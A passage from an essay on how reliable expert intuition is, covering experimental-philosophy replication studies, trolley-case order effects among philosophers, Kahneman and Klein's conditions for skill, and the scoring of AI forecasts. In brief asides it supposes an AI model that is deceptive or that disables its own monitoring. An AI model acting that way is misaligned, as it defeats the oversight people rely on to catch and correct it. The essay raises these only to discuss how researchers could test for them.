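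A third objection is that the argument casts doubt on too many judgements. If philosophers should distrust judgements about whether Bob knows something, perhaps they should also distrust everyday judgements about who knows what. The argument might also undermine its own premises, because it depends on judgements about what makes a source trustworthy. Horvath thinks critics may be able to avoid this objection by targeting only the way philosophers use cases, typically to reach conclusions about what is possible or necessary, but regards the matter as unsettled.

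Machery's 2017 book, *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, gives a stronger version of the argument that extends to cases nobody has tested. Machery argues that philosophical cases tend to share features that lead judgement astray. They describe unusual situations, include vivid but irrelevant details that are hard to ignore, and separate things that normally go together, as Truetemp separates being accurate from having any reason to think so. Most of the cases that experimenters had examined seemed vulnerable, so Machery infers that most of the others are too, and concludes that philosophers should suspend judgement about them unless they have a reason to make an exception. Philosophers would then have to give up many questions about what knowledge or free will must be in every possible situation, because they have no other good way to answer them.

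Weinberg (2007), in *How to challenge intuitions empirically without risking skepticism*, proposes a less sweeping test, under which a fallible source is usable if people can detect and correct its errors. Eyesight passes because people can check what they see by looking again, touching the object or asking somebody else, and they know that they see badly in the dark. Intuitions about far-fetched cases do badly. Nobody can check independently whether Charles really knows the temperature, and philosophers have little idea when such intuitions fail. Everyday judgements about knowledge do better, since people constantly compare them with what happens next.

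### Repeating the experiments

Both versions rely on experiments, and several of the best-known ones did not replicate. The first to fail was the cultural difference in the Gettier case. FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in a register of replication studies, lists a 2015 attempt by Kim and Yuan to reproduce the result for Jill's car, which found no evidence of a difference. Hamid Seyedsayamdost also failed to find the differences in the Gettier, Truetemp, faked-evidence and zebra cases. A later team did confirm one original finding, the gap between Americans and Indians in the zebra case.

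The original samples were small. With 23 East Asian students, a result of 43 per cent is compatible with a true figure between about 25 and 65 per cent. This doesn't explain why the first study found such a large gap, but it makes the later failures to replicate it less surprising.

Machery and Stich, two of the leading critics of intuitions, later worked with others on a much larger Gettier study in 23 countries. Its main result, as Knobe describes it in Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, was that most participants across cultures gave the answer philosophers expect, that the person lacks knowledge. This is some of the best evidence that the intuition is widely shared. More reflective people were also more likely to give the expected answer.

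The difference between Western and Asian answers in the Gödel case remained when many studies were combined, but it was much smaller than in 2004. Knobe reanalysed the data from van Dongen and colleagues' review of studies on intuitions about names. Across all the stories, 56 per cent of Western answers and 45 per cent of Asian answers agreed with Kripke. Both groups were also close to evenly split on the Gödel stories alone. Results on other stories were inconsistent, and in some the difference ran the other way. A general cultural difference in how people understand names would not produce this pattern. Some of the gap may come from details peculiar to the Gödel story, such as the stolen credit.

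The order effect did worse in replications. Knobe points out that the original evidence was weak. If order made no difference, chance would still produce an overall result at least as large as the original about 4.8 per cent of the time, just under the usual limit of 5 per cent. Adrian Ziółkowski repeated the experiment three times, once in Polish, and reported in *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) that he did not find the effect. Ziółkowski and others then ran it with 1,626 people, and the averages were again almost the same whichever story came first.

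The results are mixed. In a related experiment where people could answer only yes or no, 57 per cent of those who first read about the coin said that Charles knew the temperature, compared with 39 per cent of those who read his story alone. Another experiment, with a version closer to Lehrer's own, found no significant difference. An effect that appears with one answer format and disappears with another is a poor basis for distrusting intuition in general, but it is too early to say that order never matters here.

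Early findings about disgust also weakened under further study. The first experiments suggested that a foul smell or a bitter drink made people judge wrongdoers more harshly, which would be a clear case of an irrelevant influence. Knobe reports a review by Landy and Goodwin of 51 such studies with 5,102 participants. The average effect was small, and it disappeared once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The most striking single result came from a bitter-drink experiment with 57 people. When another team repeated it with 1,137, the drink made no noticeable difference.

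Despite these failures, experimental philosophy has a good overall replication rate. A project led by Florian Cova repeated 40 studies and confirmed about three-quarters of the findings, a much better rate than in similar projects in social psychology. On this basis, Horvath argues that philosophers can't dismiss the challenge by blaming bad experiments. But according to Knobe, the project confirmed 90 per cent of the studies in which researchers had changed the words of a story, whereas replications of studies that changed something in the surroundings have nearly all failed. The good overall rate therefore gives little support to claims about the effects of smells, drinks or earlier reading.

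### Knobe and the critics

Knobe expected to find that intuitions were unstable, but came to think the evidence suggested they were stable. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (Knobe, 2019) cited 30 studies in which an unexpected pattern found in one group also appeared in others. For example, people in many cultures deny that when two people disagree about beauty, one of them must be right. Some patterns also appear in young children.

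The 2021 review also covers cases where people are divided. When researchers described a completely determined universe to people in many countries, 47 per cent said someone there could have free will and 53 per cent said they could not, with no significant difference between world regions. Adleberg and colleagues examined 14 cases in which philosophers had suspected a difference between men and women. They found a difference in one, about whether a person could be a brain in a vat.

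Stich and Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, call Knobe's picture of the research "radically misleading". In the Daily Nous exchange, they say they have identified 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report differences between groups. They worry that philosophers will conclude from Knobe's work that the intuitions of educated, wealthy white Westerners are simply human intuitions.

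Knobe replies that many of the 90 studies concern personality or thinking style, areas where the 2019 paper never denied that people differ. Knobe argues in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that even the cultural studies with statistically significant differences show a surprising degree of agreement. Both sides can be right, because in a large enough sample even a tiny difference is statistically significant. One reader of the exchange suggested that philosophers should agree on how big a difference must be to count, and that the standard could vary by topic. A gap of two percentage points might matter more for how to program self-driving cars than for a theory of knowledge.

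The dispute is also partly about which groups to compare. Rose and colleagues surveyed people in many countries and found that their judgements about whether someone knows something did not depend on how much was at stake. Knobe counts this as agreement between cultures, while Stich and Machery count it as a difference between ordinary people and philosophers, some of whom have thought the stakes matter.

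Knobe's claim covers only people who receive exactly the same question in different circumstances. It does not extend to different questions that ought to have the same answer. In one experiment by Nichols and Knobe, most participants said that nobody in a completely determined universe could be fully morally responsible. But most of those asked about Bill, who lives in that universe and kills his wife and children, said that he was fully morally responsible. Knobe classes this result, along with framing effects, as inconsistency. There is evidence that framing effects occur in many cultures, which would make the inconsistency itself stable. So the evidence for stability cannot be used to defend survey answers that change with the wording of the question.

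### Which kind of variation the argument needs

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a question that has one right answer, and let m be the average of the shares who say "knows" in each group. The share of all answers that are correct is m if "knows" is right and 1 − m if it is wrong, so it can't be higher than the larger of the two.

In the first Gettier study, 26 per cent of the Western students and 57 per cent of the East Asian students said that Bob knows. The average is about 41 per cent, so at most 59 per cent of the answers could be right. In the pooled studies of names, 56 and 45 per cent agreed with Kripke, so the limit is about 51 per cent. The cultural gap is much smaller there, but the limit is lower because both groups are almost evenly divided. If each culture were split evenly, half of the answers would be wrong even with no gap between the cultures.

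The claim that many people's judgements are mistaken therefore doesn't require any difference between cultures. Knobe accepts that disagreement within a culture might have the same consequences for philosophy as disagreement between cultures would have had, but thinks somebody still has to work out the argument. In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues had already argued that philosophers should stop drawing large conclusions from theories of how names refer, because intuitions about names vary both between cultures and between individuals in the same culture.

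When people simply disagree about a case, some may have misread the story or answered carelessly, and the rest may be right. That defence is harder to make when answers differ by culture. If it holds, differences between more and less reflective people may indicate whom to believe, and Knobe suggests treating such correlations as clues about which intuitions to trust. For the Gettier case, the correlation supports the philosophers' usual answer. But someone who is good at puzzles about bats and balls isn't necessarily good at judging whether free will is possible. The puzzles have known answers, but nobody has been able to check whether high scorers are also right about free will.

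Variation within one person is more damaging than variation between people, because it can't come from different concepts or upbringings. If someone would say that Charles in the Truetemp case knows the temperature after reading one story, but would say that he doesn't after reading another, they must be wrong in one of the two situations. Experimenters usually infer this variation by giving randomly chosen groups the stories in different orders, without asking anyone about the same case twice. Most of the evidence is now against such an order effect for Truetemp, but there is solid evidence of one for trolley problems, which ask whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley. Knobe accepts that judgements about one trolley problem can depend on which others came before it, but notes that this happens only in particular combinations.

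A shift in the percentages often leaves the majority verdict unchanged. In the original Truetemp study, 68 per cent of Western students and 88 per cent of East Asian students denied that Charles knew the temperature. Philosophers who use this case to argue against reliabilism rely on the judgement that he didn't know, which most students in both groups shared. In the pooled studies of names, a gap of only 11 points puts the two majorities on opposite sides. Whether a shift reverses the majority depends on how evenly people were divided.

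However, a philosopher who thinks about a case alone may not share the majority's view. If a third of people would judge the case differently from the majority, and the philosopher is no better at judging it than other people, the philosopher's chance of being wrong is at least one in three, even if the percentages stay the same. Machery's version of the argument would need more than this to support its conclusion about untested cases. Its inference from tested cases to the rest was stronger when the Gettier and Truetemp effects seemed secure.

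Weinberg's test depends less on the replication record. Repeating an experiment can show that people give the same answer across countries and occasions, but not that the answer is right. If people everywhere were mistaken about Charles in the same way, their answers would be perfectly stable, and the experiments would not help anyone detect the error.

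## Whether expertise makes intuitions reliable

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, so a philosopher can accept the results and still reply that trained philosophers judge such cases better. This reply is called the expertise defence. Kirk Ludwig compares philosophy with mathematics, where untrained people have poor intuitions about infinite series but nobody distrusts mathematicians for that reason. Other defenders add that philosophical training helps people notice ambiguity and work out which details of a story matter.

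Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions: Are philosophers experts?*, point out that the defence makes two claims, that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and that irrelevant factors influence them less. For some years the two sides argued mainly about who had to prove this. Timothy Williamson thought that critics needed evidence about philosophers before they attacked such an important part of philosophical practice. Weinberg and three co-authors replied in 2010 that experts in other fields learn from feedback that philosophers don't get, so the defenders needed some evidence too. Researchers could settle part of the dispute by testing philosophers.

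### Trolley problems in a different order

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), an early test of this kind, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral cases to philosophers with graduate degrees, academics in other fields and people outside universities. In the Switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy person into the trolley's path.

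Participants rated how morally good or bad each action was on a seven-point scale. Everyone saw both cases, and only the order differed. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports how many people gave the two actions the same rating:

| Who answered | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
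| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Opinions about the switch are easier to change than opinions about pushing, which are fairly firm. People who have just condemned the push tend to condemn the switch as well, but seeing the switch first doesn't lead people to approve of the push. The order effect was about the same size in every group, allowing for chance. Two other kinds of case gave similar results. One compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, and the other compared snatching away a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer one.

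Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about the doctrine of double effect. In their version, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. Many philosophers have used the doctrine to explain why pushing is worse than switching. Among philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62 per cent agreed with it, compared with 46 per cent of those who had seen Push first. When the order of the moral luck cases also influenced answers in the same direction, the gap widened to 70 against 28 per cent. Non-philosophers showed no such effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggested that philosophers were using their skill to find principles that fitted judgements already influenced by the order of the cases.

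### A second experiment, with time to reflect

In a larger follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They encouraged half of the participants to reflect by telling them to think of arguments on both sides and to consider how they would respond if the case were different or described differently. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the others.

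The order of the cases still affected people's ratings. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating for pulling the switch was 3.2 when people saw that case first and 4.2 when they saw it second. Across the whole sample, 24 per cent rated Push and Switch equally when Switch came first, and 45 per cent did when Push came first. In one analysis the effect was slightly smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. People told to reflect were more likely to distinguish between the two actions, but the order influenced them just as much.

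The participants also read about a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. Some participants read a version that gave the number of deaths instead of the number saved. A scenario about a nuclear accident also had these two versions. In the first scenario they saw, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the text gave the number of deaths, and 32 per cent did when it gave the number saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent.

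Both programmes save the same number of people on average, so either choice could be reasonable, but letting the wording decide is harder to justify. The gap of 47 percentage points implies that the wording decided the choice for at least that share of the philosophers. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would mean the two versions aren't equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. If it did, the wording should have had the same effect in the second scenario, but there people's answers moved towards those for the opposite wording, as if the first scenario had anchored them.

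Familiarity made no detectable difference. Of the philosophers, 77 per cent said they already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, and 62 per cent knew about framing effects. They were no less affected than the others. The same was true of those who called themselves experts or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley actions equally was 26 per cent in one order and 56 per cent in the other, compared with 42 and 52 per cent among the remaining philosophers. The specialists seemed to do worse, but there were only 99 of them in this comparison and the difference could be due to chance. Still, the result gives no sign that specialising helps.

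The later study did not replicate the 2012 finding that the order of cases influences whether philosophers agree with the doctrine of double effect. In the later study, 59 per cent agreed with the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62 per cent after seeing it second. The evidence that order influences philosophers' verdicts on cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it influences the principles they accept.

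Other researchers have found similar weaknesses in specialists:

- Alex Wiegmann, Joachim Horvath and Karina Meyer asked professional ethicists about a version of Push with nine people on the track. Only 32 per cent approved of pushing when they saw it first, compared with 55 per cent of those who had just read a complicated case with six options.
- Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, used a test of knowledge to identify people with real expertise in the free will debate. Extraversion still predicted their judgements.
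- In a study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues, intelligence analysts were *more* prone than college students to the framing effect in the disease problem.

Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later studies have confirmed Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings on order effects. Little now supports the claim that philosophers' intuitions about moral cases are less susceptible to these effects than other people's.

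### Objections to the tests

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini separates the claim that philosophers have better intuitions from the claim that they make better use of them. Rini also finds the 2012 results puzzling, because most ethicists have taught or written about trolley problems and could simply have repeated their usual answer. The order of the cases should then have made no difference to their answers, even if their intuitions were no better than anyone else's.

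Rini considers four explanations. Some participants may not have been real experts, some may have answered without paying attention, and some may never have formed an opinion. None of these would show that expertise fails. The fourth explanation is that some philosophers' opinions change from one occasion to the next. Rini thinks even this threatens the expertise defence only if the philosophers don't realise it, because they can avoid building theories on judgements they know to be unstable. In a study by Jennifer Wright, people without philosophical training were less affected by order when they were confident, which suggests they had some sense of which judgements were unstable.

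The 2015 experiment addresses much of this, since it found the same effects in people who knew the cases, took longer over them and reported stable opinions. But the subgroups were small, and people may have been wrong about how stable their opinions had been. Rini proposes a test that would be better, which would question the same philosophers twice, ask how confident they are, and let them say that they have no settled view.

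Rini also notes that the manipulations seem to have affected only a minority of philosophers, between about 25 and 42 per cent depending on the study. These figures are minimums because they come from comparing percentages between groups, and people who shift in opposite directions cancel each other out.

In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen objects that the experiments take the cases out of context. Judith Thomson used Switch to test the idea that doing harm is always wrong, even when allowing harm is permissible. Readers of Thomson's paper have that idea and several related cases in mind, whereas people answering a questionnaire don't know what the story is for. Kauppinen suggests that seeing Push first draws attention to the reason against harming people, which affects the verdict on Switch because intuitions about Switch are weak. Philosophers can guard against this by comparing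 many cases side by side.

Philosophers also screen their intuitions, according to Kauppinen. Jeff McMahan, for example, thinks his theory handles the case of a careful driver about to kill a pedestrian in a freak accident better than a rival theory does. But he does not count this as support for his theory, because most people's intuitions about the case are weak. Colleagues also check intuitions by attacking verdicts that depend on superficial details. The 2015 result on double effect is consistent with this account, since the order of the cases changed philosophers' verdicts but not the principle they accepted.

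Kauppinen may well be right that philosophers do better in their normal work, but the evidence for this is thin. Kauppinen concedes that they are also most likely to be biased there, because they already favour a theory, and doubts that anyone can test for this expertise except by using their own judgement to assess other people's. That protects the expertise defence from the experiments, but it leaves an outsider with no independent reason to accept it. Criticism from colleagues can correct one person's mistakes, but not those the whole profession shares.

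Elijah Chudnoff argues in *Forming Impressions* (2020) that philosophers improve one another's intuitions by drawing distinctions and suggesting analogies. One reader objected that, without an outside check, nobody can tell whether the new intuitions are closer to the truth than the old ones.

### Better methods instead of better intuitions

In *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, Egler and Ross (2018) give up the claim that philosophers have superior intuitions. They think expertise lies in particular methods that may each protect against particular errors. Different intuitions come from different mental processes and go wrong in different ways, so a technique that helps with judgements about knowledge may be useless for trolley problems. They conclude that nobody can accept or reject the expertise defence as a whole.

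J. L. Austin attacked the "argument from illusion" by examining how people ordinarily use words. A straight stick can appear bent in water. A. J. Ayer and others argued that the viewer must be directly aware of something bent, which can't be the stick, and so must be aware of a mental object instead. Austin noticed that "it appears bent to her" normally suggests that she is inclined to think it *is* bent, whereas Ayer needed the words to describe only her visual experience. Decades after Austin identified this error, Eugen Fischer and colleagues found in experiments that people draw the usual inference even when the context rules it out, which may be why Ayer's argument seems convincing.

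This is a real success that other people can check. But the philosophers who made the mistake also had a philosophical education, and it didn't protect them. Later research on this type of error supports this. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, professional philosophers were better than psychology students at suppressing irrelevant inferences from words, but were no less prone to the bias that this skill seems most likely to prevent.

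Egler and Ross's approach also works well for AI risk. A researcher may have no better hunches than anyone else about whether a model is deceptive, but may know how to design an experiment that would show whether it is. People who rely on the researcher's expertise should therefore ask for an experiment rather than a hunch.

### When intuition becomes skill

Some experts do have excellent intuitions. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals who made good decisions quickly without being able to explain how. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, was much more sceptical. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to work out when each of them was right, and agreed on two conditions:

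1. The environment must be regular enough that cues a person can observe are reliably connected to what happens next.
2. The person must have a chance to learn those connections, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care units who could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests confirmed it. The infection produces consistent early signs, and the nurses had learned them by caring for many babies and soon finding out which ones were ill. Their intuition was a form of recognition, even though they couldn't always name the signs at first.

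There is nothing to learn without the first condition, and people can practise for decades without improving if the second is missing. In the Israeli army, Kahneman helped select officer candidates by watching them work through a group exercise. The assessors felt confident, but their predictions were almost worthless. Kahneman and Klein therefore warn that confidence is a poor guide to an intuition's accuracy. Wright's finding does not contradict this, because it concerns whether people would give the same answer again, and an answer can be stable but wrong.

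Feedback can also mislead. In one of their examples, an early twentieth-century doctor had a reputation for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected the ones he had predicted would fall ill.

Weather forecasting meets both conditions well. A forecaster who gives the chance of rain tomorrow knows the answer within a day or so, and can repeat this thousands of times. The atmosphere is hard to predict, but it follows the same physical laws each week, so patterns learned last year still apply. (An environment can be regular in this sense and still involve a lot of chance, as poker does.)

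Long-range political prediction meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition, which are a regular environment and a chance to learn from feedback. Somebody who forecasts that a government will collapse within 15 years may wait that long to find out, and can then blame a mistake on an unforeseeable event. There are few similar cases to learn from, and politicians react to each other and to the predictions themselves. Philip Tetlock's large study of political experts, published in 2005, found that they often did worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Kahneman and Klein don't blame the experts, because they think long-term history is too complicated for anyone to forecast well.

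Philosophers' verdicts on cases do not meet the second condition, as Weinberg had argued. Kauppinen accepts that philosophers have nothing like a chemical test for checking their judgements about whether an act is permissible.

### What AI researchers get feedback on

These conditions can hold for some of a profession's tasks and not for others. Kahneman and Klein point out that auditors, for instance, may be good at judging ordinary accounts but poor at noticing signs of fraud. So to judge AI researchers' intuitions, we need to ask which of their tasks give them regular cues and prompt feedback.

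Researchers who train models often see the effect of changing the training data or a setting within hours or days, and may run hundreds of such experiments in a career. With that much practice and feedback, they can plausibly develop a feel for which experiments will work, though this isn't guaranteed. A laboratory could check by having its researchers write down a prediction before each experiment. Experience can also go out of date, since patterns learned on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

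Feedback about the pace of progress is slower. A forecast that a model will pass some test within a year can take a year to resolve, so nobody can make and check thousands of them. The forecasts are also not independent, because one breakthrough can affect many tests at once. The company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues had watched earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be false. That feedback comes from a single run of history, and it concerns what AI can do rather than whether it will be disastrous.

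Researchers get much less feedback on rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 conversations, and a tester tries 1,000. About 90 per cent of such testers (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) would see no failure, and they would learn to trust a model that could fail about a hundred times in a million conversations. If users later discover the failures, the testers may hear about them, but often too late to remember which cues they had relied on.

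Researchers get no feedback that could train their intuitions about extinction. Even the absence of a catastrophe teaches them very little. Suppose one researcher puts the risk by 2100 at 5 per cent and another at 0.38 per cent, and both spread it evenly over 75 years. The chance of surviving the first ten years is about 99.3 per cent on the first view and 99.95 per cent on the second. The likelihood ratio is less than 1.01, so a safe decade would give neither much reason to change their mind.

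Smaller accidents could provide some feedback, as they do in aviation. But this would help only if catastrophes have the same causes as smaller accidents, and AI researchers disagree about whether they do.

| Judgement | Are there regular cues? | How soon do researchers learn the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a routine experiment will work | Mostly | Hours to weeks |
| Whether a model will pass a given test within a year | Partly | About a year |
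| Whether a model has a rare, dangerous failure | Unclear | Often only after release, if at all |
| How much a model would help real attackers | Partly, but attackers adapt | Slowly, and from incomplete reports |
| Whether AI will cause extinction this century | Unknown | Never in time to learn from it |

### Where the comparison with philosophers holds

The experimental critique applies best to the bottom rows of the table. A question about extinction resembles a strange thought experiment because it describes a situation far from anyone's experience, no one can look up the answer, and respondents have had no chance to correct earlier mistakes. Training doesn't seem to remove the influence of wording either, since AI researchers' timelines doubled when the organisers asked for probabilities instead of years.

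AI researchers are worse off than philosophers in two respects. First, the facts of a thought experiment are given, so a philosopher who is told that the trolley will kill five people doesn't have to wonder whether it might stop. An AI researcher has to estimate the facts, including how companies and governments will behave. Second, Kauppinen's defence is that quick answers to a questionnaire are not how philosophers normally use their judgement. That defence doesn't work for a survey of AI researchers, because journalists and officials who cite the survey are relying on the quick answers.

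The critique is much weaker for the technical forecasts at the top of the table. Experimental philosophers study variation largely because nobody can check whether a verdict on a case like Charles's is true. If AI researchers disagree about whether a model will pass a test by December, we can compare their forecasts with the result. A framing effect shows that at least one version of a question produced inaccurate answers, and outcomes can show which version was less accurate and by how much. Outcomes can also reveal an error that all the forecasters share, which a study of variation would miss. Ethicists' inconsistency about trolley cases is therefore not a good reason to dismiss AI researchers' technical forecasts.

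Good technical forecasts would be an equally bad reason to trust the same researcher about extinction. Researchers may have real skill at predicting some parts of the extinction question, such as whether a particular safeguard would stop a model from disabling its own monitoring, but nobody has had any practice at predicting other parts, such as how governments would respond if a safeguard failed.

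## Testing judgements against outcomes

When a forecasting question resolves, anyone can compare the probabilities people gave with what happened. A scoring rule is a formula that turns this comparison into a number, so organisers can rank forecasters or check whether a group did better than guessing.

### The Brier score

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score for that forecast is

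(p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions.

The squaring makes honesty the best strategy. If a forecaster really believes the probability is q, the score they should expect from stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

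They can change only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Scoring people on the plain distance between p and o would not be proper, because someone who believed the probability was 30 per cent would expect the best score from saying zero.

Good calibration does not guarantee a good Brier score. Suppose 100 questions ask whether various AI models will pass various tests within a year, and 20 of the answers turn out to be yes. Ruth forecasts 20 per cent for every question. Sam forecasts 80 per cent for 20 of the questions, and 16 of those turn out to be yes. For the other 80, Sam forecasts 5 per cent, and four turn out to be yes. Tom forecasts 100 per cent for the same 20 questions as Sam and zero for the rest.

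| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Sam | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Tom | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Ruth is perfectly calibrated, but she only stated the base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen, and she could have done that without reading the individual questions. Her answer was the same for the tests that models passed and the tests they failed, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Sam said 80 per cent for 16 of the 20 passes and only 4 of the 80 failures, so that answer has a likelihood ratio of 16. Tom is overconfident, but his answers are still much more useful than Ruth's.

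The columns of the table are related by a formula, in which b is the base rate:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b)

Calibration error is the squared gap between each probability the forecaster used and how often the events given that probability happened, averaged over all questions. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate.

The last term depends only on the questions, so people who answered different questions can't fairly compare their scores. Leaderboards on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open rank people against others in the same challenge, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Some subjects are also harder to predict than others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, professional forecasters on the site Metaculus, answering mostly geopolitical questions, beat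 a constant answer of 50 per cent by 0.13 points, while prediction markets on sport beat it by only 0.04.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between the small probabilities that forecasters give to very rare events. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance scores 0.98 and one who gave it 0.01 per cent scores 1.00. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them much more clearly, at 4.6 and 9.2, but only after a disaster has happened.

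### What the 2022 tournament got right and wrong

The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered questions about the next few years as well as the next century. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how participants did, including on the International Mathematical Olympiad and three AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that AI systems achieved.

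| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Treating each figure as a forecast of a yes-or-no event gives an average Brier score of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 per cent. That comparison is harsh, because any forecaster would score badly on questions chosen for their surprising answers.

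The four results favour the experts over the superforecasters, but it is hard to say by how much. If the probabilities in each column are multiplied, the results are about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That calculation assumes the questions were independent, but the same general improvement in language models contributed to all four results. On any single question, the ratio was between 2 and 4.

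Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect progress rather than from special knowledge of AI.

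Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

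These algorithms did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change will score well in every year before a catastrophe, but it can't predict the catastrophe. So the result is a good reason to check short-range forecasts against a trend line, but not to rely on one to estimate the risk of extinction.

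### The AI Impacts milestones

The AI Impacts surveys give a longer record of AI forecasts, but these forecasts are harder to score because the questions ask when something will be feasible and no organiser rules on whether a milestone has been reached.

Several of the dates were clearly too late. In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and chatbots were writing them for pupils by early 2023. The 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by around 2050. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems by September 2026. The model also scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The same survey gave even odds that by 2028 AI could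 build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download and fine-tune a language model on its own. AI agents now finish much longer software tasks.

An early arrival doesn't by itself show that a forecast was bad. If the even-odds dates are well calibrated, about half the milestones should arrive before them. The examples above also come from writing, mathematics and software, where AI has advanced fastest. Many of the forecasts about physical work and whole occupations have dates that are still years away. One gave even odds of machines replacing retail salespeople by 2043. A fair test would require someone to judge all 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, including those that AI still can't do.

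Large shifts between surveys are also a warning about the forecasts, whether or not any milestone has been reached. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Forecasters should revise their estimates when they get new evidence, but a 13-year change in one year suggests that the earlier estimate was much less secure than it looked. If revisions keep going in the same direction, forecasters should anticipate them and make a larger revision at once.

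### The forecasts of task horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's staff estimate how long a human expert takes to do each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fit a curve relating that time to an AI agent's chance of success. The 80 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80 per cent chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI spends on them.

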